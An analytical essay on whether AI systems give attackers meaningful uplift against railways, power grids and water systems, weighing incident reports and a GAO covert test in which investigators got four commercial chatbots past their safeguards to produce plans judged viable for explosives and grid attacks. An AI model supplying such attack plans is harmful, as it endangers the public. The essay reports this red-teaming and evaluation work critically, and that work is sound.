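# Whether AI Could Help Sabotage Physical Infrastructure: The Evidence and How to Measure It

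## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

Attackers can damage railways, power grids, water systems and other infrastructure in person or by breaking into the computers that run it. Since AI chatbots came into general use, governments, security companies and AI developers have been asking whether these systems make such attacks easier. A common answer is that there is no evidence yet that AI has enabled one.

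At the end of 2026, that answer is true only in the narrow sense that no public investigation appears to have established that an attack on infrastructure succeeded because the attacker had AI. It is misleading more broadly, because US agencies have described attackers using AI-written code against industrial equipment, and government testers have used commercial chatbots to obtain attack plans that they judged viable. How much this matters depends on what the same attackers could have done without AI, which the public evidence covers worst.

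### The basic terms

Physical sabotage means damage that people cause on the spot or with devices they send. In a cyber-physical attack, an intruder breaks into computers that control machinery to cause a physical effect. The best-known case is Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010 that destroyed centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. NDTV's *Iran Dials Up Cyber Attack Pressure, Targets Supermarkets, Water Systems* notes that many observers regard it as the first cyber operation to cause physical destruction. The distinction matters for any judgement about AI because much of a cyber-physical attack consists of reading documentation and writing code, which language models do well. A language model can also help a saboteur on the spot with planning, but it helps less with the physical work.

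Operational technology (OT) is the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment, unlike the office IT that handles email and payroll. At a water company, OT might let a technician turn a valve remotely to adjust pipe pressure (New Hampshire Bulletin, *Cyber threats an immense and global challenge for NH’s water suppliers*, 2026). An industrial control system (ICS) is the part of OT that runs a process, for example at a substation, at a pumping station or in railway signalling.

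A chatbot answers questions, while an AI agent is a model that uses software tools over many steps. It can run a program, read the result and choose what to try next. Developers add safeguards to both, meaning refusals, filters, monitoring and account suspensions intended to stop misuse. Test results may differ a good deal depending on whether these safeguards are on, which measures how the product behaves as sold, or off, which measures what the underlying model can do.

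Uplift is how much better an attacker does with AI than without it. The baseline is whatever the attacker could otherwise use, usually internet search, books and helpers. A chatbot that repeats a public manual gives almost no uplift to someone who would have found the manual in ten minutes, but it may give a lot to someone who would not have known which manual to look for. Uplift can also take the form of saved time, in which case one has to ask whether lack of time was the attacker's obstacle.

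### Three claims in one sentence

"There is no evidence that AI enables attacks on infrastructure" can mean that nobody has shown that an attack succeeded because of AI, that no test has shown that AI helps, or that AI cannot help. People switch between these meanings without noticing.

The claim about past attacks has the best support. Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, came close to making this claim in 2026 after studying an intrusion at a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in which the attacker had used commercial AI models. Its report *AI in the Breach* says that autonomous AI enabling the compromise and disruption of infrastructure was "not currently observed" among real adversaries, and that current models provide no novel capabilities specific to operational technology (OT). This does not rule out ordinary help from AI, and the report also says that AI has made OT more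 visible to intruders who are already inside an office network.

The most recent statement comes from the security firm Recorded Future, which had been tracking an Iranian hacking group for about nine months. Sabin (2026), in *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption*, reported on 2 December that the firm had not determined whether AI played a role in that autumn's attacks on refrigeration systems in Europe.

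It is harder to find a named proponent of the claim about tests. On 17 March 2026 a subcommittee chairman of the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) wrote to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's audit body, that the challenges of countering AI-enabled terrorist threats "are not well understood". He asked what was known about how AI had changed extremists' abilities. That request for evidence is hard to read as a finding that none existed. Whether the claim is true depends on how rigorous a test has to be to count, which is a reason to grade the evidence.

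Hardly anyone in the field seems to say outright that AI cannot help. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (August 2026) comes closest. It argues that cyber-physical attacks have stayed rare because, although many people want to carry them out, few understand the machinery well enough to break it. But the article also rightly treats AI as a possible way to close that gap. If attackers mainly lack engineering knowledge and models can supply some of it, that is a reason to expect uplift.

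A stronger version of the argument identifies a different obstacle. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, from the research institute GovAI, examines an attack that would cause $100 billion in economic damage. It finds no single narrow technical step that most limits the attacker. The main constraint seems to be the operational capacity to coordinate many different skills against dozens to hundreds of targets. A model that only answers questions would leave most of that problem unsolved. However, GovAI considers attacks causing $10 billion in damage to be qualitatively easier, so its analysis is not reassuring about smaller attacks.

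If AI could not help, no attack would have succeeded because of it, and no sound test would show a benefit. But a lack of known AI-caused disasters would not prove that AI cannot help. AI might help somewhat, it might help a lot but have found few willing users, or it might have enabled successful attacks that nobody has traced to it.

Preparation for an attack can also be mistaken for harm. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), a joint US warning from August, describes attackers using AI-generated scripts against industrial controllers, the small computers that switch pumps and valves. The agencies assess the activity as likely reconnaissance and preparation, and list disruption and damage as possible consequences. Yet OECD's *AI-Generated Exploits Used in Ongoing Attacks on U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an entry in an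 online monitor of AI incidents, carries a machine-written label that describes the use of AI as having already led to significant harm. The entry includes a warning not to take it as the OECD's official view, but anyone counting incidents from such a monitor would still count this one.

### Grades of evidence

Five kinds of finding turn up in this debate. They lie at different distances from the conclusion that AI enabled an attack:

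1. A model gives relevant information.
2. Experts judge a plan workable.
3. People with AI outperform people without it.
4. A real attacker used AI.
5. The attack would have failed without AI.

The items on the list do not strictly build on one another. An attacker may use AI for work he could easily have done himself, so showing that he used it does not show that it gave him uplift.

Showing that AI can provide relevant information is easy, but it is weak evidence on its own because so much of that information is public. Such a demonstration can still look impressive. An executive at the security company Claroty told Sabin that the company had used AI to recreate six months of manual research on a make of refrigeration equipment in 28 minutes, for about $6. The saving may well be real, but the account includes no comparison with a second team doing the same task without AI. People recreating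 known findings can also recognise a right answer, whereas an attacker starting from nothing would have no known findings to check against.

Expert judgement of a plan is stronger evidence, because an expert has checked whether the pieces fit together. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, which reports on covert tests of four chatbots in spring 2026, provides this level of evidence. GAO acknowledges that the information "wasn't new" but puts the time needed at hours instead of weeks or months. Its published summary describes no comparison group, so the time saving is a judgement rather than a measurement. A written plan is also little evidence of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and struggle to pass on in writing.

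The only direct way to measure uplift is to compare people who have AI with people who don't. People who say no test has shown that AI helps usually have this standard in mind, and it is a fair one if they state it.

The August advisory is strong evidence of use by real attackers, because five agencies put their names to it. The agencies also wrote that AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time needed to develop working tools of this kind. That is a claim about uplift, and the advisory gives no baseline for checking it. Outside specialists broadly agree on the direction. Brian Proctor, who runs a company that tests the security of industrial systems, says in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools* (Greig, 2026) that the barrier used to be expertise and is now time. Experts interviewed for *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) thought that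 AI was reducing the time and knowledge intruders need, but not fundamentally changing how they get in. These opinions are informed and deserve some weight, though several of the people quoted work for firms that sell protection.

The last grade requires evidence of what would have happened without AI, and the French supermarket attack of October 2026 shows how hard that is to establish. Intruders interfered with refrigeration at hundreds of shops and spoiled food. An Israeli incident responder told NPR that AI appeared to be helping Iranian hackers understand industrial refrigeration equipment quickly (McLaughlin, 2026, *A new cold war*). But The Korea Times' *Caught cold* (2026) reports that the head of France's cybersecurity agency blamed the French attack on "basic security shortcomings". A French security engineer said that a 15-year-old could have done it, according to Yeni Şafak's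 *French supermarkets hit by cyberattack on refrigeration systems*.

If the engineer is right, the attackers did not need AI, even if they used it. But his remark is not conclusive, because an attack that looks trivial to a specialist afterwards may have been too difficult for the attackers without help. To settle the matter, an investigator would need to know what the attackers knew before they used a chatbot.

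It can also be hard to prove that a particular attack would have failed without AI, even when AI makes attacks more likely to succeed. Suppose 20 out of 100 attempts succeed without AI and 30 out of 100 succeed with it. AI then accounts for ten of the thirty successes, but an investigator might be unable to tell whether a particular success is one of the ten. AI could therefore raise the number of successful attacks by half without producing a case that meets the highest grade of evidence.

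### When absence of evidence counts

Failing to see something is evidence against it only to the extent that we would expect to see it if it existed. For example, seeing no animals in a garden is good evidence that it contains no elephant, but poor evidence that it contains no beetles, because beetles are easy to miss.

The following numbers are hypothetical, chosen to show the reasoning. Someone starts out 50% confident that AI gives attackers real help. If it does, they think there is a 40% chance that a public case would have appeared by now. If it does not, no such case would have appeared. They look, and find none. Had AI been helping, the chance of finding none was 60%; had it not, 100%. The new confidence is therefore

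(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.3 ÷ 0.8 = 37.5%.

The empty record should lower this person's confidence from 50% to 37.5%, which is still far from concluding that AI does not help. The result depends mostly on the 40% figure. If reporting were near-perfect, that figure might be 90%, and confidence would drop to about 9%. There are several reasons to think the true figure is low.

There are few cases in which AI could be seen helping with sabotage, because few attacks reach the machinery. Only a handful of the roughly forty incidents in the security firm Kaspersky's survey of attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026 did so, according to Help Net Security. Evidence is even scarcer for the largest attacks. GovAI's $100 billion scenario involves four orders of magnitude more disruption than any grid cyberattack on record, so we would expect not to have seen one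 on that scale whether or not AI helps.

Secrecy lowers the figure further. In September 2026 an FBI official said of cyber criminals' use of AI that "it's happening now". Combs (2026), in *FBI working with private sector and US allies*, reports that the bureau then clarified that he had not been referring directly to the suspected Iranian intrusions at US water systems, and would not comment on those. Operators may not disclose or notice attacks. The head of a New Hampshire water company told the New Hampshire Bulletin that there had likely been more attacks "that we just don't know about".

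Courts are also slow. When police arrest a suspect and seize a phone, the suspect's messages to a chatbot may become public only at trial, perhaps a year or more later, and a guilty plea can keep much of the material out of open court. A case from the summer of 2026 could easily still be unknown to the public at the end of that year.

Chat logs are the best evidence of what a model contributed. Developers may hold them but don't generally publish them, though OpenAI announced in October 2024 that it had banned accounts linked to Iranian hackers who had used ChatGPT to research industrial equipment. If an attacker runs a model on his own computer, no developer has a log. Without logs, outsiders have only indirect evidence. Sabin reports that Recorded Future observed traffic between servers probably associated with the Iranian group and servers hosting Anthropic's Claude, which suggests contact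 but doesn't show what the group asked or received. Dragos could describe AI's part in the Monterrey intrusion in detail because another firm had recovered the attacker's own materials, which investigators will not often have.

If these obstacles halve the hypothetical 40% to 20%, an empty record lowers confidence only from 50% to about 44%. If they halve it again, to 10%, confidence falls only to about 47%, so the person learns almost nothing from the empty record. The assumption that no case would appear if AI gave no help is also too generous, because an automated label can easily mistake preparation for harm. If the chance of such a false alarm is 10% and the original 40% is unchanged, an empty record lowers confidence to 40% instead of 37.5%.

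## What a damaging attack requires, with or without AI

The public record contains too little evidence to establish whether AI has enabled an attack, so this section examines what stops attackers. AI could make a large difference if attackers mostly fail because they lack information or computing skill, but it will make much less difference if they fail because they lack materials, access or nerve.

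Attacks on railways suggest that people can cause a lot of disruption with little technical knowledge, while attacks through control systems have required far more. AI therefore seems more likely to change what attackers can do through computers than what they can do on the track, although it might lead more people to try either kind of attack.

### Six requirements

An attacker needs a motive, a target, some understanding of how the target works, materials or access, the ability to carry out the attack and, if they want to stay out of prison, a way to avoid arrest. Information can meet only some of these needs.

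| Requirement | Is it a matter of information? | What information cannot supply |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | No | A motive, and the resolve to act on it |
| Choice of target | Mostly | A feel for what a failure would really disrupt |
| Knowledge of the system | Mostly | Local arrangements that nobody has written down |
| Materials or access | Only in part | Possession, physical presence, help from an insider |
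| Execution | More so on a computer than on the ground | Practised skill, composure, luck |
| Avoiding arrest | Only in part | Discipline, and somewhere safe to go |

The row on access covers both physical sabotage and cyber-physical attacks, but access differs between them in an important way. A saboteur has to get himself or a device to the target, while an intruder can sometimes get into a network by writing code. In that case, a model that writes code helps with access as well as planning.

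An attacker's need for AI also depends on their backing. A government that sponsors sabotage can give its recruits money, materials, instructions and a refuge, so they need a chatbot less. Someone acting alone has to get all of these some other way, and AI can supply only the instructions.

### Sabotage on the French and Polish railways

On the night of 25–26 July 2024, hours before the opening ceremony of the Paris Olympics, arsonists damaged equipment at three sites on the French high-speed rail network. The attack affected about 800,000 passengers, according to the security company CYJAX in *UK vs Europe* (2026). Railway staff worked through the weekend, and the national operator SNCF declared the repairs complete on Sunday, according to DW's *Olympics* (2024). Trains ran normally from Monday morning, three days after the fires. The transport minister said repairs and lost business would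 very probably cost millions of euros, the broadcaster eNCA reported.

Officials disagreed about how much the attackers needed to know. Franceinfo's *Sabotages sur le réseau TGV* reports that the outgoing prime minister, Gabriel Attal, saw signs that the attackers knew the network, and that the outgoing interior minister, Gérald Darmanin, called the attacks extremely well targeted. Investigators considered whether somebody inside SNCF had helped. But a manager at SNCF Réseau, the branch that runs the tracks, thought publicly available information would have been enough to choose the sites.

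If the manager was right, the attackers could easily have found for themselves almost any information a chatbot could have provided. If the ministers were right, the attackers may have had an insider, who would probably have been a better source than a chatbot. Chance also played a part, because maintenance workers who happened to be out that night saw people at a fourth site and called the police, and the intruders fled.

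Nobody has publicly established who was responsible. Darmanin said the sabotage resembled the usual methods of the far left, but he also urged caution and wondered whether someone had manipulated the culprits. His caution was justified because a group of leftists had been wrongly accused over similar incidents in 2008, as The Connexion's *TGV and Eurostar disruption ends but who carried out French attacks?* recalls. The opinion magazine Causeur, in *Sabotage et terrorisme d'ultragauche*, has since noted that no court has definitively held the far left responsible.

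In Poland, the attackers allegedly had state support. On 15 November 2025 an explosion damaged the railway between Warsaw and Lublin, which carries military aid towards Ukraine. Polish authorities blame two Ukrainian men who they say worked with Russian intelligence and left for Belarus straight afterwards. The Kremlin denies involvement. Interia's *Sabotaż na kolei. Krok prokuratury w sprawie Volodymyra B* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged a third man in October 2026 with helping the two men. Prosecutors allege that he drove them to the area in September 2025 to scout it, which would mean they prepared for about two months.

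Despite all that preparation, the physical damage was slight. Prime Minister Donald Tusk told parliament that the explosion failed to derail a passing freight train and that the driver did not even notice it (gov.pl, *PM Tusk in Parliament*, 2025). He called another attempt on the same line "completely ineffective". Elsewhere on the line, damage forced a train with 475 passengers to brake sharply.

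Tusk did not rate the attackers' skill or say how long the repairs took. Michigan Public's *Russia's hybrid warfare rattles Poland and NATO* (2026) describes a visit to the site a few months later and mentions a small section of recently repaired track.

The French attackers used simple means against well-chosen sites and disrupted far more journeys than the Polish attackers, who used explosives and allegedly had the help of a foreign intelligence service. This suggests that the choice of target matters a great deal. Choosing a target is one of the steps where a chatbot could in principle help, but the French attackers evidently chose well without one.

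The Polish failures are harder to interpret. According to Tusk, the attackers wanted to cause a railway disaster. They may have failed because they were unlucky or because they did not understand well enough what they were doing. If they lacked understanding, better technical advice might have made the attack much worse, so their failure does not prove that advice is useless.

An attack can also serve the attacker's aims without doing much damage. After the explosion, Poland announced that it would close the last Russian consulate in the country and deploy up to 10,000 soldiers to help protect infrastructure, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Poland plans to charge 2 Ukrainians with sabotage of terrorist nature* (2025). Tusk argued that Russia wants fear and disorder as well as damage. An attacker who aims to cause fear and disorder does not need much engineering knowledge, with or without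 AI.

### A cyber attack on the British rail network

The fires in France and the explosion in Poland damaged particular places, but an attack through computers might affect a whole network at once. In *The economic impact of a systemic cyber incident to the rail network* (2025), a study for the British government, the consultancy KPMG tried to estimate what that would cost. In its hypothetical "reasonable worst-case scenario", attackers disable a digital system shared by trains across Great Britain. Some lines stop immediately, while the rest of the network keeps running at reduced speed. KPMG assumed the disruption would last a week.

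KPMG put the total cost at about £1.8 billion, made up of roughly £123 million for Network Rail, which owns the infrastructure, £281 million for delayed passengers and up to £1.4 billion in lost output. Most of the lost output figure is based on the assumption that construction firms and their suppliers would produce less in proportion to the materials that failed to arrive by rail. KPMG acknowledges that this is an upper bound, because firms could find some of those materials elsewhere. Even that upper bound is only about 0.05% of annual GDP.

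The French minister's "millions" covered repairs and lost business but not effects on the wider economy, so it is fairer to compare them with the £123 million for Network Rail than with the total. The French fires probably still cost a good deal less, but the gap is much smaller than the one between the headline figures.

KPMG had no real attack of this kind to study, so it used data from Storm Eunice, which hit Britain in February 2022. It assumed that 53% fewer trains would run each day. A storm is a reasonable stand-in for the loss of services, but the cost estimate assumes that the attack has already succeeded, so it doesn't measure how hard the attack would be.

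KPMG assessed likelihood separately and without numbers. It thought a cyber incident was highly likely to affect the rail sector's operations within one to two years, but gave a low likelihood to one causing significant disruption across the network within two years. Recent incidents had often affected ticketing, a much less serious effect than stopping trains.

KPMG also argues that, unlike conventional attacks, cyber attacks can be repeated and spread widely at little extra cost. That is true once somebody has a working attack, but it doesn't account for the cost of developing one. The best evidence on that cost comes from outside the railways.

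### What Stuxnet and the Ukrainian grid attacks took

The Stuxnet attack required detailed knowledge of one Iranian plant, software written for that plant's equipment, and a way into the plant, which was not connected to the internet. Most analysts attribute the attack to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially acknowledged it. The New York Times reported in 2011 that Israel had tested the software on centrifuges like Iran's. A language model might help write such software today, but it could not provide centrifuges for testing it.

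The attacks on Ukraine's electricity grid needed less exotic resources. In December 2015, after months inside the networks of three regional power companies, intruders cut power to about 225,000 customers. Staff restored supply within hours by operating equipment by hand. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, and the US electricity industry's information-sharing centre reviewed the attack in 2016. They judged that the intruders' greatest strength was their long reconnaissance and well-synchronised operation, more than their tools or technical expertise.

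A year later, attackers used purpose-built software to cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over both attacks. So an experienced state team spent months or more on each operation, and the outages lasted hours at most.

But preparation times were falling before today's AI systems arrived. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, studied another Russian attack that caused a power cut in Ukraine in October 2022, weeks before the release of ChatGPT. It estimated that the attackers might have developed the part of the attack aimed at industrial equipment in as little as two months. So if an attack team took two months over similar work in 2026, its speed alone would not be evidence that it had used AI.

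Reconnaissance like that seen in Ukraine in 2015 consists largely of reading, mapping networks and working out what equipment does. AI agents are fairly well suited to these tasks, and the joint US warning in August 2026 about AI-written scripts concerned this kind of preparation. The Ukrainian cases therefore give more reason to worry about AI than Stuxnet does.

### How much one better step is worth

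A simple model shows why help with one step can matter a great deal in relative terms and little in absolute terms. Suppose that an attack has three steps and fails if any of them fails. Then

chance of success = chance of sound planning × chance of access, given the planning × chance of execution, given both.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the three chances are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3. The attacker then succeeds 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 1.2% of the time. If AI doubles the chance of sound planning to 0.8 and changes nothing else, the success rate rises to 2.4%. One could accurately say either that AI doubled the danger or that it added 1.2 percentage points to a small chance.

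| Case (invented numbers) | Planning | Access | Execution | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.2% |
| AI doubles the planning chance | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.4% |
| AI makes planning perfect | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3.0% |
| AI also helps with the other steps | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.4 | 4.8% |
| Novice without AI | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.15% |
| Novice with AI | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.4% |

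The bottleneck, the step that most limits an attacker, is the one with the most room for improvement. Doubling any one of the three chances doubles the result, but a low chance can rise by a larger factor than a high one. Perfect access would raise success from 1.2% to 12%. An AI system that helps only with planning could raise it to 3% at most, even with perfect advice, because access and execution would still fail most of the time.

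Novices would gain the most, as their two rows show. The novice gains a factor of sixteen because planning was his worst step, while an experienced attacker, who already plans fairly well, gains a factor of two. However, the example assumes that the novice is as good at access and execution as everyone else, which probably overstates a real novice's ability.

The steps also affect one another. A better plan might involve an easier way in or a simpler action, in which case AI raises all three chances at once. In the table, modest improvements in access and execution turn a doubling into a fourfold increase. A test that scores only written plans would not measure this effect. It could also overstate AI's usefulness if plans that scored well would not work at the real site.

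The chance of success per attempt is only part of the risk:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × average damage per success.

If AI raises the chance of success from 1.2% to 2.4% per attempt, 100 attempts would produce an expected 2.4 successes instead of 1.2. If AI also encourages another 100 equally capable people to try, the expected number rises to 4.8. For a single group making ten independent attempts, the same increase raises the chance of at least one success from about 11% to about 22%. Arrests cut such a series short, so avoiding arrest matters more for a campaign than for a single attack.

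Damage varies even more than the number of attempts. In January 2026, people damaged electricity transformers near Toulouse 73 times over six nights. They cut power to 4,300 homes and caused €80,000 to €90,000 of damage, or around €1,200 an incident, according to the prosecutor's figures in Boursorama's *Transformateurs Enedis dégradés* (2026). Raising the chance of success by 1.2 percentage points adds about €14 of expected harm per attempt for an attack of that size, and about £22 million for one as costly as KPMG's scenario.

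The chance of succeeding at the larger attack must be far below 1.2%, so the £22 million is not an estimate. But it shows why the small absolute gain is not reassuring by itself. The risk depends on whether AI helps with attacks that do a thousand euros of damage or a billion.

### Reasons to expect little help from AI

The Toulouse case also supports the simplest argument against worrying about AI, that crude attacks do not need it. The prosecutor sent four farmers for trial and said three of the arrested men had admitted taking part. Cable thieves cause a good deal of disruption without meaning to. In 2024 Network Rail recorded 108 thefts, which caused 69,275 minutes of delay and cost £3.3 million, according to CYJAX.

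People can do worse than that without any sophistication. A passenger train derailed in Normandy in September 2026, injuring 44 people, and President Macron afterwards warned of Russian covert operations in Europe. But *Francúzska polícia zadržala troch podozrivých z vykoľajenia vlaku* (24hod.sk, 2026) reports that police detained three men in November on suspicion of offences including attempted theft, and that investigators had found no link to Russia.

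If disruption is this easy, the most likely reason it is rare is that few people both want to attack infrastructure and are willing to risk prison for it. In that case, lack of information would not be the main limit on most physical sabotage, and making information easier to get would change little. I find this argument convincing for small attacks but much weaker for large ones, because someone who can black out a village may not be able to black out a country.

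Another argument is that tacit knowledge is hard to convey. In a well-known 1974 study of laboratories trying to build a new type of laser, the sociologist Harry Collins found that none had succeeded from written sources alone, and that those that did succeed had been in contact with people who had already built one. If trained physicists could not copy a laser from a journal article, an untrained attacker will presumably struggle with instructions on a screen. Michael Kenney similarly argued in *Beyond the Internet* (2010) that online manuals give terrorists a poor substitute for hands-on training and experience.

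Both studies deal with written material, which cannot answer a reader's questions. A reader who gets stuck can ask a chatbot what went wrong. Although the chatbot has never done the job and cannot watch the reader work, it may identify the mistake from a description or a photograph. The old evidence therefore probably understates what AI can convey, but nobody can tell by how much without testing people.

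Tacit knowledge is also less of a barrier in software, because a programmer or an AI agent can run code, see it fail and try again within seconds. In a cyber-physical attack, this works until the code has to move real machinery. The attacker then needs the equipment or a good simulation to test on, or has to experiment on the victim, who may notice.

Finally, redundancy limits the harm from a successful attack. Ukrainian engineers switched the power back on by hand, SNCF had its trains running normally in three days, and in KPMG's scenario most British trains keep moving, though slowly. This is good evidence that a single attack usually does limited harm. It is weaker evidence that simultaneous or repeated attacks would, because repair crews and spare parts are finite. KPMG warns that attackers can easily repeat cyber attacks and so prolong the recovery.

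### Where AI could still matter

AI might increase the number of attackers, which would weaken the argument that few people want to attack infrastructure. Some people who are angry enough to act may give up because they don't know how to begin, and continued help from an AI assistant could get them further. These newcomers would probably be less competent than existing attackers and easier to catch, but with enough additional attempts, the number of successful attacks could still rise.

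Russia's recruitment of saboteurs in Poland gives some idea of how this works without AI. *Akt oskarżenia w sprawie działań dywersyjnych na rzecz obcego wywiadu* (2026), an announcement by Poland's security agency, reports that prosecutors indicted an 18-year-old in July 2026, accused of carrying out sabotage tasks for the Russian services. People with no obvious qualifications can evidently take part if somebody directs them. A chatbot could do some of that directing for a person with no handler, but it couldn't pay him or get him out of the country. Even recruits with professional handlers often get caught: Poland had detained 55 people over sabotage by November 2025, according to Prime Minister Donald Tusk.

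AI might also shorten preparation, which could help even an attacker who is in no hurry, because the police would have fewer chances to notice something. Tusk told parliament that Poland had recently detained eight people for trying to scout strategic sites. But AI may not speed up every step. The suspects in the Polish case allegedly visited the area about two months before the explosion, and no model could have made that visit for them.

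Coordination may matter more for the largest attacks. The French arsonists struck several places in one night, which a small group can arrange on its own, but in GovAI's $100 billion grid scenario, coordination was the main constraint. AI agents could plausibly do some of the coordinating if the whole operation ran through computers. They would not remove the need for people in an attack that had to be carried out in person at a hundred sites.

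AI can occasionally remove the need for physical access. In December 2025, a fake image of a damaged bridge briefly halted trains in northern England, and whoever made it did not have to go near the railway.

The strongest reason for concern is that AI might supply the engineering knowledge that most would-be attackers lack. In the 2015 attack in Ukraine, a skilled team spent months learning inside the victims' networks. An AI agent that could learn the same things in days would make such an attack possible for groups that could not sustain an operation for months. Researchers can use simulated equipment to test whether current agents can do this.

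## Government tests of chatbots as attack planners

Information matters most when an attacker is choosing a target and learning how it works, so a chatbot ought to be most useful for planning. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) describes in detail the fullest public test of that idea, the covert exercise mentioned earlier.

All four chatbots GAO tested gave its investigators information for attack plans that GAO judged largely viable. This is good evidence that the safeguards in use in spring 2026 could not stop a persistent user. It is much weaker evidence that the chatbots made an attack easier, because GAO did not measure how well its investigators would have done without the chatbots.

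### How GAO ran the tests

Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on Congress's Joint Economic Committee, asked GAO to investigate malicious uses of commercial AI. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), GAO chose ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, four widely used American platforms, based on survey and web-traffic data. Its investigators used the consumer models available that spring, which Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists as the GPT-5 series, Claude 4, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4. Some of these names cover several models of differing ability, so the list does not identify which model gave a particular answer.

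In one of GAO's two scenarios, the imagined attacker wanted to cause mass casualties with explosives. In the other, he wanted to cause economic harm by attacking the electrical grid. Investigators randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario. They tested each platform once, according to *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (Siegel, 2026). GAO has not disclosed which company's chatbot produced which plan.

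The random assignment kept investigators from giving a platform the scenario they expected to suit it. Everyone in GAO's tests used AI, so the exercise was not a randomised trial, in which chance would have decided who used it.

*AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, by the consultant Markus Brinsa, gives the most detailed account of the procedure. The investigators posed as ordinary people who knew little about AI. They started with prompts prepared from published research. When those failed on all four platforms, they had to improvise. They had agreed to end each test as soon as the platform gave them potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours if it did not. All four platforms gave such information in less than 12 working hours.

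That figure does not predict how long an untrained person would need, because an auditor posing as a novice still knows how to research a subject and has colleagues to consult. GAO itself says the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. But the stopping rule also means that the investigators did not try to get the best plan they could, and someone willing to spend another week might have obtained a better one.

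### How GAO checked the plans

GAO called information viable if a person "would likely be able to carry out plans made with the information provided", according to Brinsa. Investigators researched the plans, visited suggested locations and checked whether they could obtain the suggested materials. They also consulted experts, including the commander of a big-city fire department's bomb squad and a director at an association of electric companies. They did not build or attack anything, and they left some steps unverified because of safety and time constraints.

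The explosives plans were more accurate than the grid plans. Kevin Walsh, GAO's director of IT and cybersecurity audits, said the bomb squad commander had confirmed that the devices would work. In Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026), he also said the two explosives platforms had no hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and acknowledged some problems with the other two. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026) reports that investigators who visited the grid sites found that one plan had put roads in the wrong place and another had overlooked high walls.

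Walsh may have judged the explosives plans slightly too favorably. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) mentions a proposed date that did not match any scheduled event. GAO's table of results shows exact dates only for the explosives scenario, so the mismatched date may have come from one of those plans.

The errors in the grid plans concerned local details, which a chatbot has little way of knowing. They offer only modest protection, because an attacker could find them by visiting the site, as GAO did. But a visit would give the police or the site's guards a chance to notice him, and an attacker who trusted the chatbot and skipped the visit might discover only during the attack that his plan did not fit the site.

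"Viable" is also a poor measure of how much damage a plan would do. Walsh said that experts had confirmed that the grid attack would cause an impact, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). An impact could be a brief local power cut or a long regional one. The men accused of the explosion on the Warsaw–Lublin line evidently had a workable plan, yet the driver of the passing freight train did not notice the blast. In 2013, unknown attackers did more than $15 million of damage to a substation near San Jose, California, but the operator rerouted power and avoided a major blackout.

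GAO accepts that the success of a real attack would depend on circumstances beyond the information the chatbots supplied, but it concluded that its investigators "could have caused grave harm" if they had been malicious and carried out the plans. This conclusion is easier to accept for the explosives scenario, where an expert had said that the devices would work. Supporting it for the grid scenario would also require an estimate of how many customers would lose power and for how long, which a judgement that a plan is viable does not provide.

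The two grid tests also only weakly confirm each other. GAO's table lists a different type of attack for each platform, although FedScoop reports that both platforms suggested the same type. GAO therefore has only one result for each type of grid attack.

### The missing comparison

GAO accepts that the information was not new. Its main concern is that the chatbots compiled it in hours rather than weeks or months. It adds, in a passage that CBS News quotes, that the chatbots could also produce ideas that basic research would not readily have found.

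An attacker may benefit more from ideas he would never have had on his own than from faster research, which matters little if he is in no hurry. GAO did not measure either benefit, because nobody attempted the same task without AI.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, raised this objection in its reply, saying that GAO had no baseline for what people could do without a model and so had not measured uplift. Anthropic has an obvious interest in playing down the result, but it is right about the method. According to IBTimes UK, GAO acknowledged that a controlled comparison would be useful and said that measuring any speed advantage was outside the scope of its work. That fairly describes a project about how people could misuse AI, although GAO itself had emphasised the speed advantage.

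OpenAI objected that GAO had not consistently separated ChatGPT's contributions from those of the investigators, outside research and GAO's own analysis. MeriTalk confirms that the investigators assembled the plans from the platforms' responses, outside sources and their own experience. In response, GAO pointed to its methodology and said that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that someone could use in an attack.

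Letting investigators combine a chatbot with a search engine and what they already know is realistic, because a real attacker would do the same. But the result then shows what a team achieved with a chatbot, so measuring the chatbot's contribution requires subtracting what the team would have achieved without it.

GAO's tests give some indication of how good the investigators' plan was, but not of how much the chatbot improved it. Measuring the improvement requires knowing how well the same investigators would have done in the same number of hours with only a search engine. Suppose, hypothetically, that experts scored the plan 7 out of 10. The chatbot added 1 point if the investigators would have scored 6 with only a search engine, but 5 points if they would have scored 2.

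An older experiment shows that the first number can be misleading on its own. RAND's *Red-Teaming the Risks of Using AI in Biological Attacks* describes a test, published in 2024, in which several dozen researchers worked in small red teams for seven weeks to plan a hypothetical biological attack. Some teams had access to language models, and others had only the internet. A panel of experts graded the plans and found no significant difference between the two groups.

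A team made up entirely of language model specialists got the highest score. The organisers read the team's chat logs and found that its plan relied on information from academic literature available online, not from the AI. Under GAO's design, the plan would have counted as a striking demonstration of what AI can do.

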